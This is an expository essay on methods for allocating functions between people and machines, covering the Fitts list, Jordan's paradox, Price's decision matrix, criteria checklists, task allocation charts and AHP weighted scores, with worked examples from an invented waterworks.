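# Structured methods for allocating functions between people and machines, and what their record implies for AI agents

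## What function allocation is, and why a list of strengths did not settle it

Function allocation is the design decision about which parts of a system's work people will do and which parts machines will do. A function is a piece of work the system must get done, described without specifying who or what does it. A task is what a particular person or machine does to carry out a function, though many writers use the two words loosely. For example, keeping a house warm is a function. Someone can feed a stove whenever the rooms get cold, or a thermostat can measure the temperature and switch a boiler on and off. With the thermostat, the person still chooses the temperature but also has a new task, noticing when the boiler has failed. Much of the difficulty in function allocation comes from such new tasks.

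Function allocation is a formal step in designing the control room of a nuclear power plant. Idaho National Laboratory (2024), a US government research centre, follows guidance from the US nuclear regulator when it plans control-room upgrades. Engineers identify which plant functions the digital control system can best handle and which the operators can, and they analyse the operators' tasks separately. For example, if the operator is assigned the function of keeping the water in a vessel at a set level, the task is to read a gauge and work a valve. If the control system is assigned that function, the operator's task is to watch the system and take over when it fails. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expected its guidance on assigning functions to be most useful to designers of new systems, who have many of these decisions to identify, make and document.

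### The 1951 list

Research on the question began with air traffic control. The US Air Navigation Development Board paid for a plan of psychological research to run alongside its plans for new equipment, and ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University wrote it. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, considered four possible future systems. At one extreme, automatic equipment would do everything. At the other, people would keep most of the critical tasks, with the help of better displays, communication links and computers. To choose between such systems, the group wanted general answers about what people do better than machines.

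The Fitts list, as later writers call it, contains 11 statements. Six describe abilities in which humans appeared to surpass the machines of the day, including detecting very faint light or sound, improvising, exercising judgement and reasoning inductively (drawing a new principle from a mass of observations). The other five describe abilities in which machines appeared to surpass humans, including responding quickly, repeating routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, and doing many things at once.

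Some of the statements were based on measurements. For example, the human eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. In experiments, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin recovering by instruments, much longer than an autopilot needs. The group admitted that on other points it had little better than informed opinion.

Fitts and colleagues hedged their list more carefully than its later reputation suggests. They wrote that they "cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future", and they wanted much more specific data on human abilities before anyone tried to fix the best division of labour. They noted that they had not dealt directly with money, training, maintaining seldom-used skills, or how many years a person can last in a job. The same chapter also gives advice that no list of strengths would yield.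 The group argued that people monitor automatic equipment poorly because long inactivity leaves them bored and inattentive, so machines should as a rule monitor people, and people's tasks should be active and interesting.

De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, report that Fitts himself became critical of the list and by 1962 was calling the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". They defend it as a scientific theory that describes which functions designers do in fact automate. As a method for deciding what to automate, it has several faults, and much of the later work on method is an attempt to repair them.

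### What the list leaves out

A designer who reads the list literally gives each function to whichever of human and machine performs it better. That gives no guidance when both perform it well, because either would do and something else has to settle the matter. It gives none when both perform it badly either, and there the function probably needs a redesign more than it needs a winner. (H. E. Price's decision matrix, a method of the 1980s, deals with this by plotting human and machine performance on two separate axes.)

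Whether a person or a machine is better at a task also depends on the circumstances. Fitts and colleagues reported that automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely from overload during disasters, when informed opinion held that human switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through. On an ordinary day the automatic exchange is presumably better. In 1996 Hancock and Scallen, quoted by de Winter and Dodou, called the allocation problem in general "chronically underspecified", because designers never know enough about future situations to describe every task in the list's terms.

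A list of strengths also treats functions one at a time, but in a working system they affect one another. According to the 1951 report, a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in manual control. The pilot needs that skill when the autopilot fails, so giving the routine function to the machine can make the person worse at the emergency one. Dekker and Woods (2002) argued from effects of this kind that no "who does what" list could work, because automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. If they are right, strengths that a designer measures before the machine is introduced may not hold afterwards.

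The list leaves out cost, the quality of jobs and the surrounding organisation. A small case in the 1951 report illustrates what can go wrong in these areas. Air-route control centres had new flight progress boards, and in most centres their arrangement kept the assistant from seeing what the controller was doing. The assistant therefore could not help with important parts of the work and learned little of the controller's job. The older boards had suited on-the-job training well. Fitts and colleagues thought that the Civil Aeronautics Administration, which ran the centres, might soon have to set up special schools. The problem there was equipment layout, but allocation can do the same damage. If a machine takes over the assistant's routine work, the next controller may not have had the training that work provided, and a designer could not have foreseen this from a function-by-function comparison.

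### Jordan's paradox

Nehemiah Jordan raised a more basic objection in 1963. He accepted that the facts in the list were correct. What he rejected was the idea of comparing people with machines in the first place. The argument, which others later restated, runs roughly like this:

1. To say who performs a function better, a designer must describe the human's performance and the machine's performance in the same terms.
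2. Those terms have to be ones that fit a machine, such as inputs, outputs, speeds, error rates and explicit rules.
3. A precise description of human performance in such terms amounts to a specification, and engineers can in general build a machine that meets it or does better.
4. So every function that a designer can compare ends up with the machine. People keep only the functions that nobody has managed to describe, and they keep those without having won any comparison.

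A designer who follows the list to its logical conclusion will therefore, in Jordan's words, "design the man out of the system". Fitts had seen the problem a year earlier, in 1962. He wrote that if psychologists understood how a man performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and engineers could presumably use the model to build a device that did the job as well or better. If engineers could not build the device, that would only show how much psychologists still did not know.

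De Winter and Dodou reply that the paradox rests on a misreading. They argue that Fitts and colleagues were not treating people as machines, because the human side of the list includes improvisation, judgement and inductive reasoning, which are distinctively human abilities that nobody could describe in mechanical terms. This is a convincing defence of what the group believed, but a weaker defence of the list as a method. If nobody can describe judgement as a requirement that a machine could meet, a designer who assigns judgement to the human has not compared the human with a machine.

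The boundary between what people and machines can do has also moved. The reply uses the example that in 1951 nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively. Yet in 2011 de Winter and Dodou themselves counted machine learning as inductive reasoning by computer. Machine learning also weakens part of the paradox, because a program that learns from examples can take over a function that nobody has described exactly.

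The step from describing to building is also doubtful because it takes less knowledge to measure how well a person does something than to make a machine do it. In 1951, psychologists could measure the sensitivity of the human ear and say that no existing microphone was as efficient at low energy levels. That was a real comparison, and it favoured the human. Jordan's conclusion looks more like a claim about the long run. A comparison with one year's machines can favour the human, but the result holds only for a limited time.

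### The rules designers fall back on

Designers still have to decide how to allocate functions. More than sixty years after the list, Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, saw little progress in balancing roles and functions between people and computers. Designers of automated systems have often followed simple rules. Grote, Waefler and colleagues describe three, the cost, leftover and comparison principles, in *The Theoretical Rationale of the STSD Tool*.

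Under the cost principle, a designer gives each function to the human or the machine, whichever does it more cheaply. This comparison leaves out costs that are hard to quantify, such as the loss of know-how. Inagaki (2018) notes that a very monotonous task goes to a person if it would cost too much to automate, and he compares the result to Charlie Chaplin tightening bolts on the conveyor belt in *Modern Times*. One person may also end up with several unrelated tasks. Because the tasks were divided by price alone, people may wrongly assume that the machine is handling a task that is theirs.

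Under the leftover principle, designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest. The principle rests on the view that technology guarantees efficiency and safety and that people are a source of error. As early as 1960, J. C. R. Licklider described the result in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, writing of large computer-centred systems whose operators were responsible mainly for functions that had "proved infeasible to automate". The remaining work can be substantial. Bainbridge (1983) described the classic aim of automation as replacing human control, planning and problem solving, but cited the observation that even highly automated power networks need people to supervise, adjust, maintain and improve them.

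The comparison principle applies the Fitts list literally, assigning each function to whichever of human and machine performs it better. Grote and colleagues object that this assumes human and technical abilities can be compared on a single quantitative scale. They also point out that it can produce a job nobody can do. If a designer automates the control of a process because people cannot control it well enough, someone still has to supervise the automation in real time, and that person cannot control the process well enough either. The 1951 warning about monitors would apply even to a supervisor who could.

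Grote and colleagues say all three rules fall short because no designer who follows them sets out to create a meaningful job. Under the cost and leftover principles especially, jobs are by-products of technical design. Grote and colleagues favour complementarity, which means designing human and machine roles so that together they achieve what neither can alone. This approach also starts from differences in strength. People are good at ill-defined problems, and technology is efficient at well-defined ones that an algorithm can handle. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider hoped for a similar partnership, in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work in between. But Grote and colleagues argue that a person given the ill-defined problems will solve them only with the right competence and the motivation to use it, so the designer has to shape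 the work to support both.

Critics of complementarity usually complain that it is vague. De Winter and Dodou grant that theories of this kind help designers see which variables matter, but object that designers cannot tell from them whether to automate a given function, and that they are hard to test. That is a fair criticism of complementarity as a bare principle, so a method built on it has to supply criteria that a design team can apply.

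Each of these rules can produce a fixed allocation, in which the designer decides who does what before the system runs. In a dynamic allocation, a function can pass between person and machine during operation, for instance when the operator's workload rises. Dynamic allocation makes sense where either could perform the function acceptably.

The formal methods that followed the list fall into three families. Matrices and procedures take a designer through the decision in set steps. Pulliam, Price and colleagues published a decision matrix and a set of allocation rules for control rooms in *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions*. Checklists and scoring methods have the designer rate the options for each function against stated criteria, which are sometimes weighted. Sociotechnical methods, such as Grote and colleagues' KOMPASS, have designers work on technology,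 jobs and organisation together, with the people affected taking part.

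## Price's decision matrix

In their 1983 report for the US nuclear regulator, Pulliam and colleagues rejected the comparison principle's assumption that allocation has only one dimension, so that a machine must be good at whatever people are bad at. They pointed out that people and machines are both very good at slowly sorting objects by size, and that neither is well suited to weighing many competing values. They therefore wanted separate judgements of how well a person and how well a machine would perform each function.

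Later writers call the plot Price's decision matrix, after H. E. Price, who co-wrote the report. Some date it to a 1985 paper by Price, but the 1983 report already contains it.

### The decision space and its regions

The plot has human performance on the horizontal axis and machine performance on the vertical axis, each running from unsatisfactory to excellent. Each function is a single point. A diagonal from the bottom left to the top right joins the points where a person and a machine would do equally well. The machine would do better at functions above the diagonal, and the person would do better at those below it. Pulliam and colleagues call the plot a decision space at this stage, before they add any other boundaries.

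A list of strengths gives no guidance in two corners of the plot. Near the bottom left, the function may be impossible for any person or machine to carry out safely. Pulliam and colleagues give the example of piloting an aircraft in the early days of flying. Near the top right, the designer can more or less choose between a person and a machine. Pulliam and colleagues add that anywhere close to the diagonal, the designer can decide mainly on other grounds.

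The decision matrix adds boundaries to the same plot. A vertical line marks the lowest human performance the designer would accept, and a horizontal line marks the lowest acceptable machine performance. Two sloping lines enclose a band in which the expected difference between human and machine performance is small. Pulliam and colleagues count five regions, but the overlap of the two unacceptable regions is effectively a sixth.

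| Region | Expected performance | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable for automation | The machine falls below its minimum and the person does not | Give the function to a person by default |
| Unacceptable for humans | The person falls below the minimum and the machine does not | Give it to a machine |
| Unacceptable for both | Both fall below their minimums | Redesign the function, or keep it only as a last resort |
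| Human preferred | Both are acceptable and the person is substantially better | Give it to a person unless something else overrides |
| Automation preferred | Both are acceptable and the machine is substantially better | Ordinarily, give it to a machine |
| Small difference | Both are acceptable and neither is much better | Decide on cost, workers' preferences or proven design experience |

These rules are defaults, and Pulliam and colleagues accepted that cost, legal restrictions, workers' preferences or an inability to build the ideal system could override any of them. The matrix determines only whether a person or a machine would be the better component for controlling the system.

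The two minimums also partly answer Jordan's objection to comparing people with machines. *Semi-Structured Decision Processes* (Kaliardos and Hansman, 1999), a study of how people and computers share decisions, notes that there is an allocation problem only when both the human and the machine can perform the function. A designer checks this by comparing each of them with what the function requires, not with each other. For example, a team does not need a common scale for people and machines to conclude that no person could react fast enough. Jordan's objection therefore has little force in the three unacceptable regions. It applies in full to the sloping lines, because "substantially better" is meaningful only if the same score represents the same level of performance for a person and a machine.

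### A worked example with invented scores

Pulliam and colleagues attached no numbers to the matrix. The example below uses invented functions, scores and boundaries. Suppose a team designing a small waterworks scores people and machines from 0 to 10 on each function. The minimum acceptable score is 4 for both. The difference counts as small if the machine's score divided by the person's is between 0.8 and 1.25 inclusive.

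| Invented function | Human | Machine | Machine ÷ human | Region | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an odd smell in the water matters | 8 | 3 | not needed | Unacceptable for automation | Person |
| Adjusting the chlorine dose every second | 3 | 9 | not needed | Unacceptable for humans | Machine |
| Predicting next month's pollution upstream | 3 | 2 | not needed | Unacceptable for both | Redesign |
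| Explaining a supply cut to residents | 9 | 5 | 0.56 | Human preferred | Person |
| Recording readings from many sensors | 5 | 9 | 1.80 | Automation preferred | Machine |
| Switching on a standby pump | 8 | 8.5 | 1.06 | Small difference | Cost, preference or experience |

The comparison principle would give the same answer as the matrix for four of these. But it would assign the pollution forecast to a person, who scores 3 to the machine's 2, and the waterworks would then depend on a forecast that neither can make acceptably. Under the matrix, the team would revise the design instead. They might add a storage tank, so that the works can shut its intake when polluted water arrives and no longer needs the forecast. The comparison principle would also assign the standby pump to a machine because the machine scores half a point higher, even though the staff might have good reasons for wanting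 to run the pump themselves.

The grid below applies the same invented boundaries to every pair of whole-number scores. A capital M or H marks a preference for the machine or the human. A lowercase m or h marks a function that goes to the machine or the human by default because the other scores below the minimum. An equals sign marks a small difference between the scores, and an x marks a redesign.

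```
Machine
 10 |  m  m  m  m  M  M  M  M  =  =  =
  9 |  m  m  m  m  M  M  M  M  =  =  =
  8 |  m  m  m  m  M  M  M  =  =  =  =
  7 |  m  m  m  m  M  M  =  =  =  H  H
  6 |  m  m  m  m  M  =  =  =  H  H  H
  5 |  m  m  m  m  =  =  =  H  H  H  H
  4 |  m  m  m  m  =  =  H  H  H  H  H
  3 |  x  x  x  x  h  h  h  h  h  h  h
  2 |  x  x  x  x  h  h  h  h  h  h  h
  1 |  x  x  x  x  h  h  h  h  h  h  h
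  0 |  x  x  x  x  h  h  h  h  h  h  h
    +----------------------------------
       0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10
                                 Human
```

Now suppose the team must allocate one more function, spotting a slow leak from the flow readings. They score people at 5 and the machine at 6. The ratio is 1.2, so the difference is small and the team should consider cost and what the staff want. If they score the machine at 7 instead, the ratio is 1.4 and the matrix favours automation. The boundary is a machine score of 6.25. An engineer who overrates leak-detection software by one point therefore changes the result, and the team may never discuss cost or the staff's wishes.

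This sensitivity is common across the grid. Both scores reach the minimum in 49 whole-number pairs, and in 23 of these a one-point error in a single score can change the result. Pairs in the far corners are safer. For example, if people score 5 on a function and machines score 9, the function stays with the machine even if the team has misjudged either score by a point. The matrix is therefore most reliable where the answer was probably already obvious, and near its boundaries it requires more precise scores than a team is likely to produce.

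A single point can also combine parts of a function that suit different allocations. Pulliam and colleagues expected a large proportion of functions to need some steps under human control and some automated. In an invented example, a function has two equal parts. People score 9 and machines 5 on the first, and the scores are reversed on the second. Both average 7, which puts the function in the middle of the band, although each part has a clear answer. Pulliam and colleagues told designers to split such a function and treat the parts separately. That helps, but the result then depends on how finely the team has divided the work before plotting any points.

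### Why the boundaries have no numbers

Pulliam and colleagues deliberately left out numerical boundaries. Each axis sums many variables, and they thought both sums "resist quantification". They reasoned that nobody can sensibly place a boundary on an axis that can't be given a scale.

Both axes are also forecasts, because the team has to predict how well people and machines will control a system that exists only as a concept. The human forecast depends on other design decisions, such as crew size and training. A function may look unsuitable for two operators but suitable for three, so its point on the plot may move if the staffing changes.

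Better data might have narrowed the uncertainty, but Pulliam and colleagues found almost no quantified data on the mental work that mattered most. They distinguished physical tasks, such as shovelling coal or typing, from tasks that take place mainly in the operator's head. An observer can measure typing, but a control-room operator watches instruments, compares readings, predicts what the plant will do, and then perhaps touches a control for a moment. An observer who sees that touch cannot tell from it how the operator reached the decision or what the operator expects to happen next. Pulliam and colleagues thought that even with data, there would be too many interacting variables for any algorithm to analyse. Kaliardos and Hansman report Price's view that the context-dependent information a designer needs to compare people with machines is rarely available.

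The design team writes descriptions instead of scores. For human performance, it describes the problems operators would face and the critical control work. For the machine, it describes technical limits, costs, and the information-handling steps that would be hard to automate. Two competent teams could read the same descriptions and disagree about whether a function belongs in the band or in a preferred region, and no measurement would show which team was right.

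The band's shape causes a further difficulty. Pulliam and colleagues bounded it by lines of constant proportional difference, which is why the worked example uses a ratio. Ratios make sense for quantities with a true zero, like length or weight, but it is unclear what zero performance would be. If the waterworks team had used a scale from 5 to 15, the leak function's scores would have been 10 and 12 instead of 5 and 7. The same judgements would then have given a ratio of 1.2 instead of 1.4, putting the function inside the band. Pulliam and colleagues did not settle where the scale starts. They labelled the low end of the human axis "unsatisfactory" when they introduced the matrix and "impossible" later in the report. Anyone choosing numbers for the boundaries would therefore first have to define what the scores measure.

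They were also inconsistent about cost. When they introduced the matrix, they listed cost among the considerations outside it, to be used when the difference in performance was small. Later in the report, they told engineers to include cost when assessing the machine on the vertical axis. A team that followed both instructions could count a machine's high price against it twice, first by placing the function lower on the plot and again when deciding a close case.

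Research since then has not produced an agreed scale. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a preprint by staff of the US nuclear regulator, reviewed 123 works on function allocation and levels of automation published after 1983. About 39% of them described purely qualitative approaches, which allocate functions by criteria stated in words, without measured quantities. About 24% were quantitative and 27% mixed the two. The reviewers found no statistically meaningful sign that the quantitative approaches were newer. They left out research on driving, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

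Some of the quantitative methods avoid forecasting by measuring people while they work. Dickerson and colleagues describe one in which a person and a robot assemble a device together. An algorithm first divides up the tasks by how demanding they are. The system then records the person's completion times and errors, and if the person slows down or makes too many mistakes, it gives the robot more tasks until the person recovers. But the method needs a working system, or at least a good simulation, and Price's matrix was meant for designers who had neither.

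### The rules around the matrix

The matrix is one part of a longer set of allocation rules. Price and Pulliam briefly outlined the work behind the 1983 report in *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*. Under their rules, designers make the mandatory allocations before comparing people with machines. A function must go to a machine if, for example, regulation requires it, people could not survive the conditions, or the response has to be faster than any person can manage. It must go to a person if, for example, someone has to develop a strategy or decide what an event means. Designers then allocate each remaining function to whichever is the better choice, or to a combination of the two. Price and Pulliam offered aids for these decisions but wrote that the decisions "remain judgmental".

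Mandatory allocations correspond roughly to the matrix's unacceptable regions, and best-choice allocations to the regions where both person and machine are good enough. But Pulliam and colleagues put a function that the law requires a machine to perform in the region "unacceptable for humans", even if people would perform it very well. The region therefore includes anything that has to be automated, and a function's position on the horizontal axis may not show how well people would perform it. A reader of the plot could mistake a legal requirement for a judgement about human ability.

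Mandatory allocations can also go out of date. Price and Pulliam listed detecting patterns or trends as a function that might have to go to a person. Dickerson and colleagues write that automation, including machine learning, now rivals or exceeds people at some tasks once considered uniquely human.

Two of the rules cover matters that the matrix cannot show, one of which is the job as a whole. Price and Pulliam have designers ask whether the emerging work would be acceptable to an operator, and change the design so that operators feel supported and important and have a coherent job within a reasonable structure of authority. Even if every function on the plot were in its proper region, the operator could still have the same jumble of tasks as under the cost principle.

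The other rule covers what Pulliam and colleagues call cognitive support, meaning whatever an operator needs to keep an accurate mental picture of the plant. Operators who control a process by hand update that picture constantly because they need it to decide what to do. When a machine takes over, they may lose both the information and the practice. A designer who plots only how well the machine performs the function will not see this loss.

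Pulliam and colleagues give an example from a nuclear plant in which an automatic device hides a leak from the operator by working properly. The device keeps the water at a set level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure of the reactor's cooling system, which looks easy to automate. If a small leak begins, the device draws on the coolant reserves to keep the level up, and the operator may notice nothing until the alarms sound. The operator's first response is then to increase the flow from the reserves by hand, without realising that they are already empty.

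Their remedy was to automate a function only if operators had cognitive support. The designer has to give operators the right information and require them to use it regularly. They thought a good display would not be enough, because an operator who only watches learns more slowly.

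## Checklists, allocation charts and weighted scores

Price's matrix leaves close cases, such as the standby pump in the invented waterworks, to be decided by cost, workers' preferences or experience, but it provides no way to weigh these factors. Designers can include them in the decision by using a criteria checklist, a set of task allocation charts or a weighted score.

### Longer lists and criteria checklists

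Researchers first extended the Fitts list by writing longer ones. Edwards and Lees compiled one for process control, and Swain compiled another. *Automation Applications in an Advanced Air Traffic Management System* (Mertes and Jenney, 1974) also included a procedure for applying its list. Mertes and Jenney were working on a US Department of Transportation study of automation in air traffic control, for a system that might enter service in the 1990s. The study team thought that earlier researchers had defined tasks well and chosen criteria carefully, but had left the step from criteria to decision so vague that designers could fall back on their own opinions.

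The team divided air traffic management into 17 functions and then into 265 tasks, each small enough to assign entirely to a person or a machine. From nearly 200 publications they drew about 200 statements on human and machine performance, which they sorted under six capabilities: monitoring, sensing, information processing, interpreting, decision making, and storing and retrieving information. They then reworded the statements so that they no longer compared people with machines. For example, they had concluded that machines excel at watching for rare, random events, while people are easily distracted, but the rating form listed only "monitoring of infrequent events".

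For each capability a task needed, raters scored how closely the task matched descriptions of this kind, and a high score counted towards automation. Nobody asked them whether a person or a machine should do the task. Thirty-two people with experience in systems engineering, human factors, computing or air traffic control took part, and 27 finished. The team combined the roughly 21,000 ratings into an Automation Index, which ranked the tasks from most to least machine-like.

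The ratings had a reliability coefficient of 0.822, and the team considered anything above 0.60 acceptable. Individual raters may have agreed less than this suggests, because the Spearman-Brown coefficient the team used normally describes the pooled judgement of a whole panel, and pooling cancels out a lot of individual disagreement. If that is what the team calculated, an average correlation of only about 0.15 between any two raters would have been enough to produce 0.822. The raters also judged 20 of 22 tasks that existing systems had automated to be highly suitable for automation, but they knew the field and may have recognised those tasks.

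The index also has a more basic weakness because the team placed tasks on a single line from uniquely human to uniquely machine. Pulliam and colleagues later rejected the assumption that tasks fit on such a line. Tasks that people and machines both do well might end up in the middle with tasks that neither can do. The rating form listed about forty factors for people to consider, far more than Price's two axes, but the team reduced the answers to one number where Price would have kept two. That number was also only relative, so it ranked the tasks for automation without showing where to stop, and the team warned that readers might take it as an absolute verdict.

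Longer lists also tend to have overlapping categories. The team admitted that theirs might overlap, but with limited time they chose a workable scheme over a perfect one. Their examples of monitoring include vigilance for warning signals, and their examples of sensing include detecting an alarm signal, so a task that involves waiting for an alarm could count as machine-like twice for much the same reason.

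*Allocating functions in computer integrated manufacturing* (Clegg, Ravden and colleagues, 1989) reviews existing approaches and their weaknesses, then sets out requirements for a method that designers could use. It deals with factories in which computers link design, planning and production, where Clegg and his colleagues thought allocation mattered for the people as well as for the system. The paper then describes a new method, from the team's work on a project in ESPRIT, a European research programme on information technology, and assesses its potential usability. Setting out the requirements before the method was sensible, because a thorough checklist is no help if a design team can't get through it. But an assessment of potential usability is weaker evidence than a record of designers using the method without its inventors.

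*Human‐Machine Function Allocation in Manufacturing Systems* (Johnson and Offodile, 1991) describes the basic process in manufacturing as matching what a person or an automated system can do with what the work requires. A checklist suits this because the designer can add requirements that would not fit on a plot. Usability BoK's *Function Allocation*, a reference page from the Usability Professionals Association, gives a procedure of this type based on 1998 work by Sujan and Pasquini. Designers first analyse the tasks and the setting, then work through the stages below. The questions in the last column are invented.

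| Stage | Factors to consider | Question about the standby pump |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory allocation | Technical limits, ethics, safety, demands beyond human ability, hostile surroundings | Must the pump start faster than anyone could reach it? |
| Permanent allocation | Criticality, cost, training or knowledge, unpredictability | What would an automatic switch cost? |
| Dynamic allocation | Workload, need for cognitive support, differences between users, organisational learning | Should the switch take over when only one operator is on shift? |
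| Job design | Responsibility, variety, interference between tasks, communication, individual capability | Would the operators' remaining work make a sensible job? |
| Evaluation | Safety, performance, usability, cost, job satisfaction, acceptance, social impact | Do operators and managers accept the arrangement? |

Designers use the evaluation's results to revise the allocation, and then evaluate it again. The table includes most of what the waterworks team could not plot, but no rule for combining the answers. Suppose cost and training favour the automatic switch, while variety and unpredictability favour the operators. The team could count the factors on each side, but then a trivial saving would carry as much weight as a serious loss of variety.

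Beevis and Essens (1997), in *The NATO Defence Research Group Workshop on Function Allocation*, report a similar limit in the techniques that a NATO study group reviewed between 1988 and 1991. Most of these techniques produced judgements of the form "man is better at" without indicating how much better, so analysts could seldom relate the results to the performance of the whole system. Usability BoK itself lists as a disadvantage that allocation guidelines are often simplistic.

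A long checklist also makes it easy to count the same thing twice. The table lists cost under both permanent allocation and evaluation. This is harmless if the team has a real price by the time of the evaluation, because they can check their early guess against it. If they still have only the guess, they count it once when they allocate the function and again when they approve the allocation. A team may also count training twice, as its own factor and as part of the cost.

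### Task allocation charts

With a checklist, as with the matrix, designers still mostly take one function at a time. A task allocation chart covers a whole piece of work, with a column for the computer system and one for each kind of person involved. The User-Centred Requirements Handbook's *Task Allocation*, a guide for designers of computer systems, recommends the charts for systems that affect whole work processes, and sees less use for them in a product with one user and one task. Its reference for the technique is a critical appraisal of the charts that Ip, Damodaran and colleagues published in 1990. The procedure is short:

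1. List the tasks and pick out those that the team could divide in more than one way.
2. For each of these, draw the present split between people and computers and the exchanges between them.
3. Draw at least two charts for the new system, each with a different split.
4. Write on each chart what it would mean for job satisfaction and efficiency.
5. Choose the chart that users find most acceptable, or draw new ones.

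Rough drawings are enough, since their purpose is to get the design team and the users talking. The User-Centred Requirements Handbook illustrates the method with two charts for reporting a fault in a cash machine.

| | Automatic call | Staff check first |
|---|---|---|
| Cash machine | Shows a warning, and calls the engineer itself if the fault is mechanical | Shows a warning |
| Bank staff | Refill the money or receipt paper if it has run out | Check the money and paper, refill them, or call the engineer |
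| Engineer | Gets the signal and rings the bank to arrange a visit | Answers the call and agrees a time |
| Advantage | The engineer hears of the fault immediately | Staff control the process |
| Disadvantage | Staff cannot look into the fault first and may feel controlled by the engineer, who may feel controlled by the machine | Staff may be slow to see the warning, leaving the machine out of service |

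On Price's matrix, "call the engineer" would be a single point, probably high on the machine axis because a machine makes the call without delay. The point would not show that the bank's staff then get a phone call about a fault they have had no chance to look at. The chart shows this because it includes exchanges between people as well as tasks.

The charts also make it easier to think of a better arrangement. For example, the cash machine could send its warning to a staff member's phone and call the engineer only if nobody responded within ten minutes. Staff would keep control of the process, and a missed warning would delay the call by ten minutes. A designer who started by asking whether a person or a machine should do the job might not have thought of this, because it uses both in a particular order.

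According to the handbook, the charts counteract the "leftover principle", the tendency to computerise as much as possible and leave users with the rest. It cites no test of this, but the claim is plausible because a team that has to draw a second chart must at least imagine assigning something to people. The only limitation it mentions is that users need some concept of the new system before they can contribute or suggest options. This is a serious problem early in a project, when the allocation is still easy to change. People who have worked with cash machines can comment on a different fault report, but operators of a plant that hasn't been built yet will find it much harder to comment on proposals for it.

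The choice also depends on which charts the team draws. If ten tasks could each go to a person or a machine, there are 1,024 ways to divide them, and the team will draw only a handful. The comments on the charts are also guesses. The main objection to having staff check first is that the machine may be out of service "for some time", and the choice could easily depend on whether that means five minutes or a weekend.

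According to the handbook, the users decide, which is clearer than anything in the matrix. But the bank's staff and the engineer are both users and may prefer different charts, and there is no column for the customers waiting for cash.

### Weighted scores

A team that has filled in a checklist or drawn its charts may still have advantages on both sides and no decision. A weighted score always produces a decision. The team rates each option on each criterion, multiplies each rating by the criterion's importance, and adds up the results for each option.

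One way to set the importance ratings, or weights, is the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. De Felice, Saaty and Petrillo describe it in *Applications and Theory of Analytic Hierarchy Process* as a structured technique for complex decisions that draws on both mathematics and psychology. People find it hard to say directly that safety deserves 65% of the weight, so the process has them compare two criteria at a time and judge how many times as important one is as the other. Judging safety to be 3 times as important as cost also sets cost at 1/3 the importance of safety.

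Suppose the waterworks managers use this process for the standby pump. They judge safety 3 times as important as cost and 5 times as important as job quality, and cost twice as important as job quality. Each row below compares one criterion with all three.

| | Safety | Cost | Job quality | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.466 | 0.648 |
| Cost | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.874 | 0.230 |
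| Job quality | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.464 | 0.122 |

The geometric mean of a row is the cube root of its three numbers multiplied together. For safety, 1 × 3 × 5 is 15, and the cube root of 15 is 2.466. Dividing each mean by their total, 3.804, makes the weights add up to 1. (Saaty's own calculation uses the principal eigenvector of the table, which gives the same weights when there are three criteria.)

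The managers were slightly inconsistent. They rated safety 3 times as important as cost and cost twice as important as job quality, which implies that safety is 6 times as important as job quality, but they said 5. Saaty's process checks for this with a consistency ratio, which measures only whether the managers' judgments are consistent with one another. Here the ratio is about 0.003, below the usual limit of 0.1, so the managers can keep their ratings.

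They then score the two options on each criterion, with the scores adding up to 1.

| | Safety | Cost | Job quality | Total with the managers' weights | Total with the operators' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic switch | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Operator | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

With the managers' weights, the automatic switch gets 0.648 × 0.6 + 0.230 × 0.7 + 0.122 × 0.2, which is about 0.57, and it wins. If the operators set the weights instead and choose 0.3 for safety, 0.2 for cost and 0.5 for job quality, the operator wins by 0.58 to 0.42, although the scores on each criterion haven't changed. If safety and cost keep the ratio the managers gave them, the operator wins once job quality's weight passes about 0.30.

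The weighted score shows the two groups that they can agree on every fact about the pump and still disagree about what matters. With the matrix, they might have argued about where the pump belonged on the plot. But the score can't settle whose weights should count. *Function allocation in complex systems*, a 2013 article, recommends making allocation an explicit and transparent stage of design that involves several groups, including end users. That is good advice, but the managers and the operators would still bring different weights. If they averaged the two sets, the pump would go to the operator by 0.503 to 0.497, and adding one more manager could reverse the result.

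The meaning of "3 times as important" is also unclear. A sensible weight depends on how far apart the options are on each criterion, and people who compare criteria in the abstract may not have thought about that. For example, if both options are very safe and one costs ten times as much, cost should probably decide, even though safety is surely more important in general.

Double counting does more damage in a weighted score than in a checklist because it directly changes the total. With equal weights for safety, cost and job quality, the two options for the pump tie at 0.5. If someone then adds overtime as a fourth criterion, it gets the same scores as cost, 0.7 and 0.3, because overtime is already part of the cost. With four equal weights, the automatic switch wins by 0.55 to 0.45, even though the new criterion adds no information about the pump.

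The scores are another weak point. The managers gave the automatic switch 0.6 for safety without having tried one. If the right figure were 0.48, the operator would score slightly higher than the switch, even with the managers' weights. Pulliam and colleagues declined to put numbers on their matrix, and a weighted score needs even more numbers than that matrix would have. Its totals look precise even when no data support them.

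Scores that add up to 1 also lack the matrix's minimums. The waterworks' pollution forecast, rated 3 for people and 2 for the machine, would score 0.6 against 0.4. It would then go to a person, whereas the matrix sends it back for redesign. Similarly, an unsafe option can win if it is cheap enough. A team using weighted scores therefore needs to rule out unacceptable options first, which the mandatory stage of a checklist could do.

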